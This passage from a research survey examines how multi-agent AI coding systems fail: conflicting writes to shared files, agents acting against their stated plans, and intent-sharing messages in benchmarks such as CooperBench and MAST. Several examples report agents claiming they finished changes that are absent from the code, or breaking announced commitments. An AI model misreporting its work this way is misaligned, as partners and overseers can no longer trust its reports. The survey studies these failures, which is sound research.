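Xia and colleagues also tested whether it helped to give the agent a short description of the finished change, such as a function's new name, before it started. With this message, the merged code worked in 89 of the 108 runs (82%). The message fixed all 36 cases in which the return type had changed. It worked less well when the function had gained a required input, because the agent sometimes edited the function itself and caused a textual conflict. This is still a partial improvement, because Git reports textual conflicts. Of the runs that merged cleanly, 93% produced working code.

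This is close to the best that a message could do. A template produced the message from the script, so it was complete, accurate and on time. Agents that are still working can only describe what they have done so far or intend to do. Other benchmarks, such as CooperBench, examine this harder case.

### Agents that divide up the work themselves

The studies of GitHub requests cover agents that mostly didn't know about each other. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents on the same team. The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, which all let a main agent start subagents, give each of them part of the job and combine the results. They gave each product 354 programming tasks, for a total of 1,062 runs. Two people read every run and labelled any coordination failures, comparing it with a run of the same task without subagents.

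They found 804 coordination failures, spread over 650 of the runs. A third of the failures (267) involved shared files or a shared environment. Since one run can contain several failures, these affected at most a quarter of all runs. Nobody had planted the conflicts, and the models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3) were much newer than those behind the GitHub requests, so this is probably the closest available figure to an everyday rate for agent teams. However, the tasks came from benchmarks, and many required writing a whole program from scratch, which involves more simultaneous writing than fixing a bug.

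In 213 cases, agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. Most often (120 cases), one agent overwrote something the team had to deliver. In one Codex run, the main agent had written and built a program in Rust when a subagent replaced the main file and the build settings with a different design. The main agent noticed, reconciled the two versions and passed the official test. A conflict counted here may therefore have delayed the team without changing the result.

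Writes of this kind made up 62.9% of the failures that Li and colleagues recorded for Codex, probably because its main agent keeps writing code while the subagents work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) note in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* that the subagents use the same folder as the main agent. They also found that subagents raised the share of hidden tests that Codex passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Any damage from conflicts therefore didn't cancel the benefit of having more agents.

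Claude Code and Kimi Code both completed significantly fewer of Li and colleagues' tasks when they could use subagents. Conflicts over shared state can explain only part of this drop, because two-thirds of the failures were of other kinds. The most common was starting so many subagents that the team ran out of time.

The remaining 54 shared-state failures happened in the agents' common environment. Two Claude Code subagents kept their test data in the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`, and each deleted and recreated it. One of them then continued with the other's data without noticing. In another run, a subagent replaced the copy of Git that the whole team was using, so every later command that called Git ran the altered program. Separate branches would not have prevented either problem, because a branch covers only the project's own files.

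There seems to be no comparable count for agents that share databases, mailboxes or live clusters. The existing figures come from staged tests, such as the paired cluster and office tasks. Anyone can replay the history of a public code repository, but companies rarely publish the history of a mailbox or a production database.

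## Why do agents act against their own stated reasoning and plans?

A reasoning-action mismatch occurs when an agent's action contradicts the reasoning or plan it has just stated. For example, an agent may write that it needs to run the tests, but then submit its work without running them. This can happen to an agent working alone and often does no harm. But agents that share files may use each other's plans to decide what is safe to change, so one agent's mismatch can spoil another's work.

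The best-known count of these mismatches comes from MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures that Khan and Yang et al. disagree about. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it by reading agents' logs (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025).

### A fix that never reached the Planner

Their example of a mismatch comes from HyperAgent, in which a Planner gives work to other agents, including a Navigator that searches the code. The task was to fix a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. When a user typed an option that pylint didn't recognise, it printed a long internal error report instead of a short message. The Navigator found the function responsible, explained the cause, and wrote a few lines of code that would catch the error and print a readable message.

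The Navigator then gave the Planner a report that named the file and the function and quoted some of the code, but left out the cause and the fix. The Planner thanked the Navigator and proposed to investigate how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had just worked out.

This may not be a mismatch, because the Navigator's job is to find code and reporting its location arguably does that. In a similar log about matplotlib, a plotting library, a Navigator also thought of a fix but didn't share it. Cemri and colleagues recorded two different failures there, withholding information and stepping outside an assigned role. If people can reasonably classify the same behaviour in different ways, the percentage for any one category is uncertain.

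### How MAST arrived at 13.2%

Six experts examined 150 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems. They noted the kinds of failure they saw until further logs revealed no new kinds. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

To test the definitions, three annotators separately labelled the same logs, five in each of three rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but it is based on 15 logs and on three people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements.

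OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 logs from seven systems. On logs that the experts had also labelled, it agreed with them at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were not among them.

Reasoning-action mismatches made up 13.2% of the failures in the collection, second only to needless repetition of steps (15.7%). Misalignment between agents, the group that includes mismatches, made up 32.3%. Cemri and colleagues call these figures prevalence, but the percentages for the 14 types of failure add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the failures found rather than the share of runs that contained each type.

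When the agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, o1 found mismatches in 20 of 100 ChatDev runs and 16 of 100 MetaGPT runs. When they ran on CodeLlama, a smaller model, o1 found mismatches in 93 ChatDev runs and 18 MetaGPT runs. Both systems had the same programming tasks, so the way a system organises its agents can matter as much as the model.

Other papers quote these figures in ways that can mislead. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 36.94% for misalignment between agents, a figure from an earlier version of MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents 13.2% and 32.3% as rates in its own runs. Its figures for the other failure modes also match the originals, which would be very unlikely in a new sample. The figures are probably reprinted and shouldn't count as a replication.

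The count is also old, since most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current models. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use a similar category, action mismatch, for actions that contradict the reasoning before them. But they planted the errors themselves, so their dataset can't show how often agents make them unprompted.

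None of the 14 definitions in MAST describes a stale read or a lost update. This supports Khan's view that the taxonomy mostly documents other kinds of failure, although o1 may have classified some stale reads as another type of failure.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured plan-following more directly. The researchers had a model write a plan, then gave it back to the model in an ordinary agent loop that did nothing to enforce it. They tested Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified).

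A program then compared the steps of each plan with the agent's actions. A run passed if every step that the program could check appeared in the declared order, even if the agent did other things in between.

The pass rate ranged from 12% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 68% for DeepSeek on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the three benchmarks other than WebArena, but Gemma's result on SWE-bench is below that range. Agents were much less likely to keep to longer plans, as Qwen's results show.

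| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 36.1% | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

A long plan has more steps to get wrong, so agents could fail long plans more often even without forgetting them. Suppose an agent follows each step with probability 0.77, however long the plan is. It then follows a whole plan of n steps with probability 0.77<sup>n</sup>. This gives about 31% for plans of 4–5 steps, 18% for 6–7 steps and 10% for 8–10 steps, close to the Mind2Web results. On ALFWorld the pass rate fell faster than this calculation predicts, so longer plans had some further problem there. The tasks may have been harder,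 or the agents may have run out of permitted actions.

These figures are rough because people disagree about what it means to follow a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.35). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers call it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model reasons correctly but then acts against its reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested a model on a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The model had to score each option by adding its average payoff so far to a bonus for options it had rarely tried, then choose the option with the highest score. It identified the right option in 89% of its written rationales, yet it often chose the best of the options it had already tried, even when it had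 calculated a higher score for another.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) looked for the gap between stated reasoning and action in a longer task. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. It can't see directly whether the port is congested or a supplier is failing, so it has to infer this from noisy weekly figures. Each order's tool call must include a written explanation of what the agent believes is happening.

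Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played 50 versions of the game. A score of 0 matches the result of a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs, and a score of 1 matches the result of a statistical program that receives the same weekly figures as the agent. Unlike the agent, the program also knows the true probabilities behind the simulation.

All four models detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of them did worse than the rule that ignored the signs. In the games with long-lasting problems, 34% to 43% of the weeks that a model had diagnosed correctly still ended with the importer out of stock. Deb and Krishnan warn that some of this reflects severity, since a problem bad enough to notice is also hard to survive. The two lowest-scoring models ran out of stock least often in the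 weeks they had diagnosed. Their low scores seem to have come from spending too much on protection.

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still place a bad order without acting against its reasoning. For example, it may recognise that the port is congested and decide to stop ordering until the congestion clears. That decision is a mistake, because goods ordered during the congestion would arrive just as it ends. But if the agent then stops ordering, its action matches its plan, and another agent that had read its explanation could have predicted what it would do.

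The same caution applies to *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested models' decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the correct next step appeared in the reasoning but not in the final decision. The gap was widest in the most cautious models. Where guidelines allowed several treatments, a model might list the right one without settling on it, then ask for more information.

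### Is the plan lost in a long context?

As an agent works, its context fills up with file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning, and an early plan may lose its influence. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, using GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The agents got their plan from their standing instructions rather than writing it themselves. The plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

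In one version of the experiment, software repeated the plan every five steps, and the agents fixed more bugs. Losing track of the plan could explain the earlier failures of DeepSeek-V3, the only agent that followed the plan more closely with reminders. The other three scored about the same for compliance as before, so the reminders must have helped them in some other way. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders.

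Forgetting also can't explain a mismatch within a single step. In STOCKTAKE, the explanation and the order are parts of the same tool call, and in the bandit test the choice comes straight after the calculation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap between beliefs and actions in games. Researchers could still read the relevant information from the model's internal activity while it was forming its action, so the model had the information but failed to use it. The gap also appeared when the model had stated its belief.

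### Does the plan drive the action at all?

Models pick up working habits in training, and these habits may determine what an agent does regardless of its plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases in the same order, while the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. When the plan instead put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. An agent that appears to follow its instructions may therefore be doing what it would have done without them.

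The plan did have some influence, since all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had generally followed the plan least. Perhaps a plan can help an agent think about a problem even if the agent doesn't carry out the steps.

Reasoning that comes immediately before an action seems to have a stronger effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in small grid worlds described in text. It took the reasoning from one decision, inserted it into another, and forced the model to act. The action followed the inserted reasoning, which would not happen if the reasoning had no effect on the action.

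*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) provides similar evidence from tasks that always required an outside tool. It compared how often models correctly judged that they needed the tool but did not use it with how often they wrongly judged that they did not need it but used it anyway. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, the first inconsistency was more common by 42.58 percentage points. In the version that reasons at length before answering, the difference was only 1.96 points. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, but such a large change suggests that reasoning first helps a model act on what it knows.

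If recent reasoning has more influence than an old plan, an agent can break its plan without contradicting itself at any single step. For example, it might think of a better approach at step 20 and follow that instead. The change makes sense to anyone who reads the whole log, but not to another agent that has seen only the original plan.

### Sensible departures and doubtful labels

Agents sometimes do better by departing from their plans. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and the bug report probably contained enough information to find the fault. It followed the plan more closely on harder problems. In a few cases, the plan hindered the agent. An agent wrote the test its plan required, but the test was faulty, and the agent spent the run trying to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, although Liu and colleagues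 warn that it may have seen the solution in training.

Oota and colleagues also ran agents under software that made them follow a fixed plan without revising it. On WebArena, DeepSeek completed 37% of tasks with the fixed plan and 47% when it was free to depart from its plan. On ALFWorld, it completed 56% with the fixed plan and 48% when free to depart. The plans in the two conditions were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that strict adherence helps in some environments and hurts in others.

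The people and models that label failures don't always allow for this. The judge in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) must count every omitted step as a failure of adherence, even if the result is just as good. The judge that Bi and colleagues use for action mismatches considers both whether the action fits the previous step and whether it advances the task, so an agent that faithfully carries out a bad idea could fail.

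Models are also unreliable at judging failures. When Bi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 logs with planted errors and no further help, it attributed only 18.15% of the failures correctly. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, asked models to reproduce the labels in MAST. Five of the open-weight models had F1 scores between 14% and 38%. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms, and a perfect match scores 100%. In the original study, o1 reached 80% with labelled examples in its prompt and 64% without them. Some of the difference must come from the models, but a definition is not very precise if a strong model needs worked examples to apply it well.

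Nobody has yet measured how many mismatches in a given set come from each of these four causes. That would require testing individual cases, for instance by putting the plan back into the context just before the agent departs from it and checking whether the agent still departs. Forgetting seems unlikely to explain contradictions within one step, but it may partly explain departures late in a long run. The published mismatch rates include some sensible changes of plan and some labelling errors, so the rate of real mistakes is probably lower.

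### When another agent relies on the plan

Suppose agent A announces that it will change `prices.py` first and `checkout.py` second. Agent B has a small change to make in `checkout.py`, so it starts on that while A is due to be working on `prices.py`. A then switches the order because starting with `checkout.py` is easier. If A were working alone, the order wouldn't matter, because both files would end up the same. But B is working in the same folder, so both agents now edit `checkout.py` at the same time and risk a lost update, even though A had a good reason to change the order and B reasonably relied on A's announcement.

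Studies of single agents can miss this kind of harm because they look at whether the agent completes its own task. In the MAST data, mismatches occurred in 10% of successful ChatDev runs and 15% of failed ones, and in about 8% and 17% for MetaGPT. The samples were too small for a firm comparison, but some runs succeeded despite a mismatch. In a shared environment, a mismatch may harm another agent whose task the researchers aren't scoring.

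Existing measures of plan adherence also omit much of what other agents need to know. The test that Oota and colleagues used ignores extra actions, so an agent that completed every planned step could pass even if it also rewrote a file it had promised to leave alone. An agent could also fail for swapping two steps whose order affected nobody. Liu and colleagues penalise unplanned work, but they classify it only by type, such as running the project's existing tests. Neither study measures whether an agent stays within the files it named, which matters most to an agent working beside it.

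Agents can also falsely report that they have finished a task. In another HyperAgent log, an agent said it had added an option to a function in Flask, a framework for building websites. A second agent then ran a test, which failed because the function didn't recognise the option, and concluded that nobody had made the change. In the matplotlib log, one agent produced some test output and noted that it was only an example, but the Planner took it for a real result and thanked the agent for running the test. A Planner that sees only messages can't check such claims against the files, as an agent working alone could.

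False announcements about future moves cause similar trouble. In the first version of DPBench, the philosophers usually didn't do what they had announced. A neighbour that believed them might do worse than one that heard nothing, because it would plan around moves that never happened.

Making agents stick rigidly to their plans would prevent some of these surprises but also stop them from adapting when a plan turns out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. Agents can tolerate each other's changes of plan if they receive notice before each change takes effect. Software can also compare each action with the declared plan before letting it run, but blocking every departure would block the sensible ones too.

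## Does telling each other their plans stop agents from colliding?

Intent sharing means that agents tell each other, in prose or in a structured record, what they are about to change. In tests on shared code, these messages have helped agents avoid editing the same lines but have seldom made the combined program work. Agents have done better when they could also see each other's code.

### Two agents with one feature each

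Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested intent sharing on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents simultaneously add different features to a project, and neither sees the other's assignment. The researchers confirmed that the two features are compatible by writing a version of the code that contains both and passes all the tests. But the features require changes to overlapping or connected code, and in 77.3% of the tasks even the researchers' separate solutions conflict. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines.

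The agents work in separate copies of the project and can't see each other's files. Either can message the other at any time, and the message appears in the recipient's context at its next step. Khatua and colleagues warn the agents that their branches have to merge, and tell them to share their approach early, with exact line numbers. When both agents have finished, software merges their code and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, the researchers also gave both features to one agent, and ran pairs that couldn't send messages.

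| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report a 25% success rate for pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, about half the rate for one agent. The table uses their detailed figures, which are slightly higher. Some loss is expected because a single agent knows both assignments and has nothing to merge. The last two columns show how much the messages contributed, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

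In a smaller test on 46 tasks from three of the benchmark's task sets, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been much easier than average, so the size of the fall may not carry over to other tasks. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, success would fall somewhat even without interference. For example, if each feature had an independent 83% chance of working, the rates would be about 69%, 57% and 47%. The measured fall was steeper, which suggests that agents interfered with each other more in larger groups.

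### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

The messages significantly reduced textual conflicts for four of the five models and took up to 20% of the agents' steps, but they didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. Agents that divide up the lines between them can avoid textual conflicts and still fail the tests, which check what the merged program does.

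One of their examples comes from Jinja, a tool that fills in web page templates. Jinja has a function that sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` setting, off by default, that determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group. Agent 2 had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function, so Git would report a conflict if each agent added its own setting.

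The agents exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 put both settings in its version. It then wrongly reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the error, and the pair failed.

A single message giving the exact default probably would not have prevented this, though Khatua and colleagues say it would have. By their own account, agent 1 had already mentioned the right default, and agent 2's report contained the wrong one in plain text. Agent 1 could have caught the mistake by comparing the two values, but it didn't.

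The way CooperBench merges code also hides some of the benefit of messages. If an ordinary Git merge doesn't produce a program that passes the tests, the software keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict. If that fails too, a small language model tries to resolve the conflict. The table gives the results for GPT-5 after each step.

| Merge method | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
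| Ordinary Git merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Keeping both agents' lines as well | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Small language model as well | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Khatua and colleagues label these figures "merge success", but the last row matches the pairs' overall success rate, so they are probably the share of pairs that had passed the tests by each step. If so, messages helped GPT-5 when Git was the only way to combine the code, but the benefit disappeared because simple software could then repair the same conflicts. With an ordinary merge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 12.3% to 16.7%. Messages may therefore help a team that relies on Git alone more than the headline result suggests, but even 20.4% is far below the 48% that one GPT-5 agent achieved.

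### A plan in the first message

Pairs that included a plan in their first message had textual conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers (32.6 per run, compared with 22.5) and asked fewer questions for each plan they sent.

These are correlations, so they don't show that an early plan prevents conflicts. Some features may be easy to separate, which would make both planning and avoiding conflicts easier. Khatua and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and found significantly fewer conflicts with early plans in seven of eight groups. But they measured difficulty by how often one agent completed both features, which doesn't measure how badly the features clash.

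Later runs with GPT-5.5 didn't repeat the pattern. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, a lead agent combined its own work with a helper's. Teams that declared early who owned which part had conflicts in 81% of cases, compared with 71% for teams that didn't. The declarations probably didn't cause the extra conflicts. Agents whose features overlap badly have more reason to discuss ownership, and a team with a lead has less need to avoid conflicts because the lead can resolve them. To test whether an early plan helps, researchers would have to make randomly chosen pairs start with one.

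### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes.

The most common cause (42%) was expectation, meaning that one agent clearly explained what it was doing but the other didn't take that into account. In one run, agent A announced that it would edit `prompts.py` and call a function that agent B was providing, and B announced where it would put its code in the file. Both plans were clear, but A wrote its part as if B's code would not be there, and the merge failed.

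In 32% of the runs the cause was commitment, meaning that an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104, at the start of a function, and later reported the check as finished. Its partner relied on this, but the merged code didn't contain the check. This is a reasoning-action mismatch that harms another agent, and the partner couldn't have discovered it because the code was on a separate branch.

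The remaining 26% were communication failures. In one, an agent asked which of several approaches its partner preferred and got no answer. Both kept working, each with its own assumptions.

The order of the three causes could easily change in another sample, because it rests on 50 runs and a lot of interpretation. But in about three-quarters of these runs, the agents had already announced their plans or made promises. Sending more messages would not have helped when the partner ignored the plan or the agent broke its promise.

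Khatua and colleagues hypothesise that a "trust paradox" underlies the expectation failures. Training makes models wary of claims they can't confirm, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent can't confirm what its partner has done on another branch, so it may keep planning around the code it can see. Zhu gives a related explanation in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, saying that models learn in training not to use language socially.

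Nobody has tested the trust paradox directly. More trust would not always help. The agent that relied on the missing check was wrong to trust its partner. If agents could inspect each other's code, they could verify their partners' claims.

### Newer models and shared code

Pairs of agents now do much better on CooperBench, mostly because researchers have given them more than the ability to send messages. In the ablation report's runs with GPT-5.5 on 50 of the tasks, pairs that could only send messages succeeded in 13 (26%), while one agent working alone succeeded in 24 (48%). GPT-5 had nearly the same rates on the full benchmark. The tasks and the software around the model differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but there is no sign that the newer model closed the gap between pairs and single agents.

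Pairs that could also exchange code through a shared Git repository succeeded in 28 of the 50. A team with a lead, a shared task list and a scratchpad, which the agents used to pass code to each other, succeeded in 31. The team succeeded in only 15 without the scratchpad and 20 without the task list. It succeeded in 35 without formal request-and-reply messages, but the difference from 31 could be due to chance.

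The CooperBench project (2026) also ran GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, later found faults in 183 of the 652 tasks. In nine, for example, a setting is named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the tests. Such faults can make a single agent fail as easily as a pair, so excluding the faulty tasks raises all the success rates.

| GPT-5.5 arrangement | 50 tasks | Full benchmark | 469 tasks left after the audit |
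|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% | 66% |
| Two agents with shared Git | 56% | 51% | 59% |
| Lead and helper with task list and scratchpad | 70% | 62% | 74% |

The last row is for teams without the formal requests. Two agents with shared Git did better than one agent on the 50 tasks but worse on the full benchmark, which is the more reliable comparison because it is much larger.

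Shared Git seems to have helped because one agent could collect both agents' work. In the full run, only 13% of the pairs merged cleanly, but 51% succeeded. The software tested only the first agent's version when the two conflicted, and there was nothing to merge when they were identical. At least 38% of the pairs must therefore have succeeded with one agent's version that already contained both features. In the teams, the lead was explicitly responsible for combining the code and typically worked for about two minutes after the helper finished. The median team took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent.

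Relic, built by Du and colleagues, has the highest reported score, 79% on the 469 tasks. Its two Claude Opus 4.6 agents exchange code, review each other's work and follow shared rules that software enforces. Its lead over the GPT-5.5 team depends on excluding the tasks that the audit found faulty, and the researchers carried out that audit while they were running Relic. With no exclusions, on the 616 tasks for which Relic had official results, it scored 63.0% and the GPT-5.5 team scored 63.5%. Relic beat the pairs with shared Git whether or not the faulty tasks were excluded.

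Du and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare three arrangements on 47 tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and Relic on 28. Splitting the work halved the success rate even with a 2026 model, and Relic's better coordination recovered the loss.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger loss with Claude Opus 4.8. In each of its 155 tasks, two developers each give their own agent a request. In 85 of the tasks, both requests change the same code, and simply combining the two solutions fails. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capitalization while the other wants the option of descending order. One program can do both, but each agent may replace the same line with a version that does only what its own developer requested.

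One agent with both requests solved 62% of these tasks, and two agents that didn't know about each other solved 16%. The other 70 tasks required the agents' parts to fit together through a shared interface, and there the rates were 86% and 57%. The researchers kept only tasks that required coordination, so the size of the loss doesn't represent everyday work.

Telling the agents about each other didn't help significantly. Letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. Their messages were generally about the right things, such as the code they shared, but the agents read them too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Expectation and commitment failures therefore persist in a much newer model.

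### Answering before the information arrives

Agents can also fail to make use of messages in tasks that don't involve merging code. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for 30 kinds of calculation among 2 to 100 agents. In the simplest kind, each agent has some of the numbers and the group has to find the largest. The agents can send messages or share files, which become visible in the next round. A run succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer.

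The researchers tested three open-weight models. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, and its success rate fell from 61% with two agents to 18% with a hundred. Larger groups also had more data to process, which made the task harder even for a single agent that had all of it. The researchers measured this effect separately for GPT-OSS-120B. On the hardest tasks, one agent with ten agents' worth of data succeeded 60% of the time, but ten agents with the data split between them succeeded only 9% of the time.

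They classified about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful. In 37.2%, an agent submitted its answer before contacting enough of the others. In one run with a hundred agents, an agent answered after contacting only 28 and gave 208 instead of 114. In 29.9%, the agents didn't agree on an answer. One group of a hundred submitted 12 different answers, although 86 agents gave the same one. In 28.6%, agents had all the data but calculated wrongly, for example getting 619 instead of 620.

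Yang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Silo-Bench, attribute the early answers to the lack of a synchronisation barrier, a rule that makes every agent wait until all the others reach the same point. They add the first two percentages and attribute 67.1% of the failures to missing barriers and conflicting states. The sum is misleading because it counts the 67 runs with both problems twice, and because the percentages are shares of all the classified runs, including successes. About 45% of the runs had at least one of the two problems, and these could make up as many as nine in ten of the failures.

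A barrier would prevent early answers, but it wouldn't make agents use what they had received. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied that problem with 32 puzzles that one agent could usually solve. They gave two agents half the information each and let them talk. All 11 models did worse, and the weakest lost about half their success rate. In failed conversations, agents more often stated things that neither had been told, failed to ask for missing facts, answered without combining the two halves, or accepted the partner's answer without working it out again. The best single predictor of the loss was whether the agents wrote out the combined facts before answering.

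Adding an instruction about each of these four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. Khatua and colleagues found that better instructions helped only marginally in CooperBench. One likely reason is that the puzzle agents could get every relevant fact by asking, whereas a coding agent can't tell from a conversation whether its partner's branch really contains a change.

Debates between agents show a similar failure to use what others say. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found reasoning errors in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Agents failed to correct an error in 94% of the failed debates but only 37% of the successful ones.

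### What a useful announcement contains

Some CooperBench pairs coordinated well. In some exchanges, the agents agreed on the exact blocks of lines each would edit. In others, one agent described two complete ways to divide the work and the other chose one. The agents confirmed these arrangements before relying on them. Such exchanges were rare, and Khatua and colleagues found them mainly in successful runs.

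An announcement has to specify what the code will do as well as where it will go. In the Jinja case, "I'm editing lines 1161–1230" kept the agents' edits from overlapping, but agent 2 couldn't learn from it which default to use. Other agents need the names, inputs, default values and return types that their own code will depend on. The messages in STALE contained this kind of detail and usually worked, but they described a change that was already finished.

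An announcement also has to be timely, which makes it harder to be specific. An agent often doesn't know exactly what it will change until it has written the code, and by then its partner may have built something incompatible. Agents could send two messages, one at the start to claim an area and another as soon as they have settled the details that others will use.

The partner should be able to check the announcement. Pasting the first line of a function into a message lets the partner compare it with its own code, but doesn't prove the function exists on the other branch or works. A test the partner can run is stronger evidence. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), two agents worked one after the other, and the first left a short test of its feature that the second had to keep passing. On 14 tasks with heavily overlapping features, this raised successes from 5 to 8. In all three extra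 successes, the second agent had previously broken the first one's feature.

The gain is small enough to be chance, and the tests made little difference elsewhere. On 14 other tasks, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's work, successes fell from 9 to 8. When agents worked at the same time on the original 14 tasks, similar tests raised successes only from 2 to 3. An agent can learn from a test that it has broken something, but it still has to find a version that supports both features.

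Finally, the other agent has to act on the announcement, and the sender can't ensure that by writing a better message. The sender can ask for confirmation, but the agents that Mediratta and colleagues studied sometimes confirmed a design and then ignored it. Software can make agreements harder to ignore, and *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes structured declarations of intent that software can enforce. Du and colleagues compared enforced rules with the same rules as text, using agents that had not helped write them. The agents' programs passed 25.4% of the tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could only read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over text was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6), so it may be quite small.

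## What changes when the agents serve different goals or different owners?

The two features in every CooperBench task are compatible, so two agents that fully shared their plans and acted on them could always succeed. But agents with different goals may understand each other's plans perfectly and still have a reason to interfere with each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions don't fit together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, as members of a team do, so two agents competing for the same prize don't qualify.

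Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5 that chose how simulated cars should make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both agents had the same goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, and either convention would have worked if both had followed it.

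### Two jobs on one server

Suppose two agents process invoices overnight on a server with limited memory. Each runs its job in either light or heavy mode, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows how many batches they finish.

| A's mode | B's mode | Batches A finishes | Batches B finishes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
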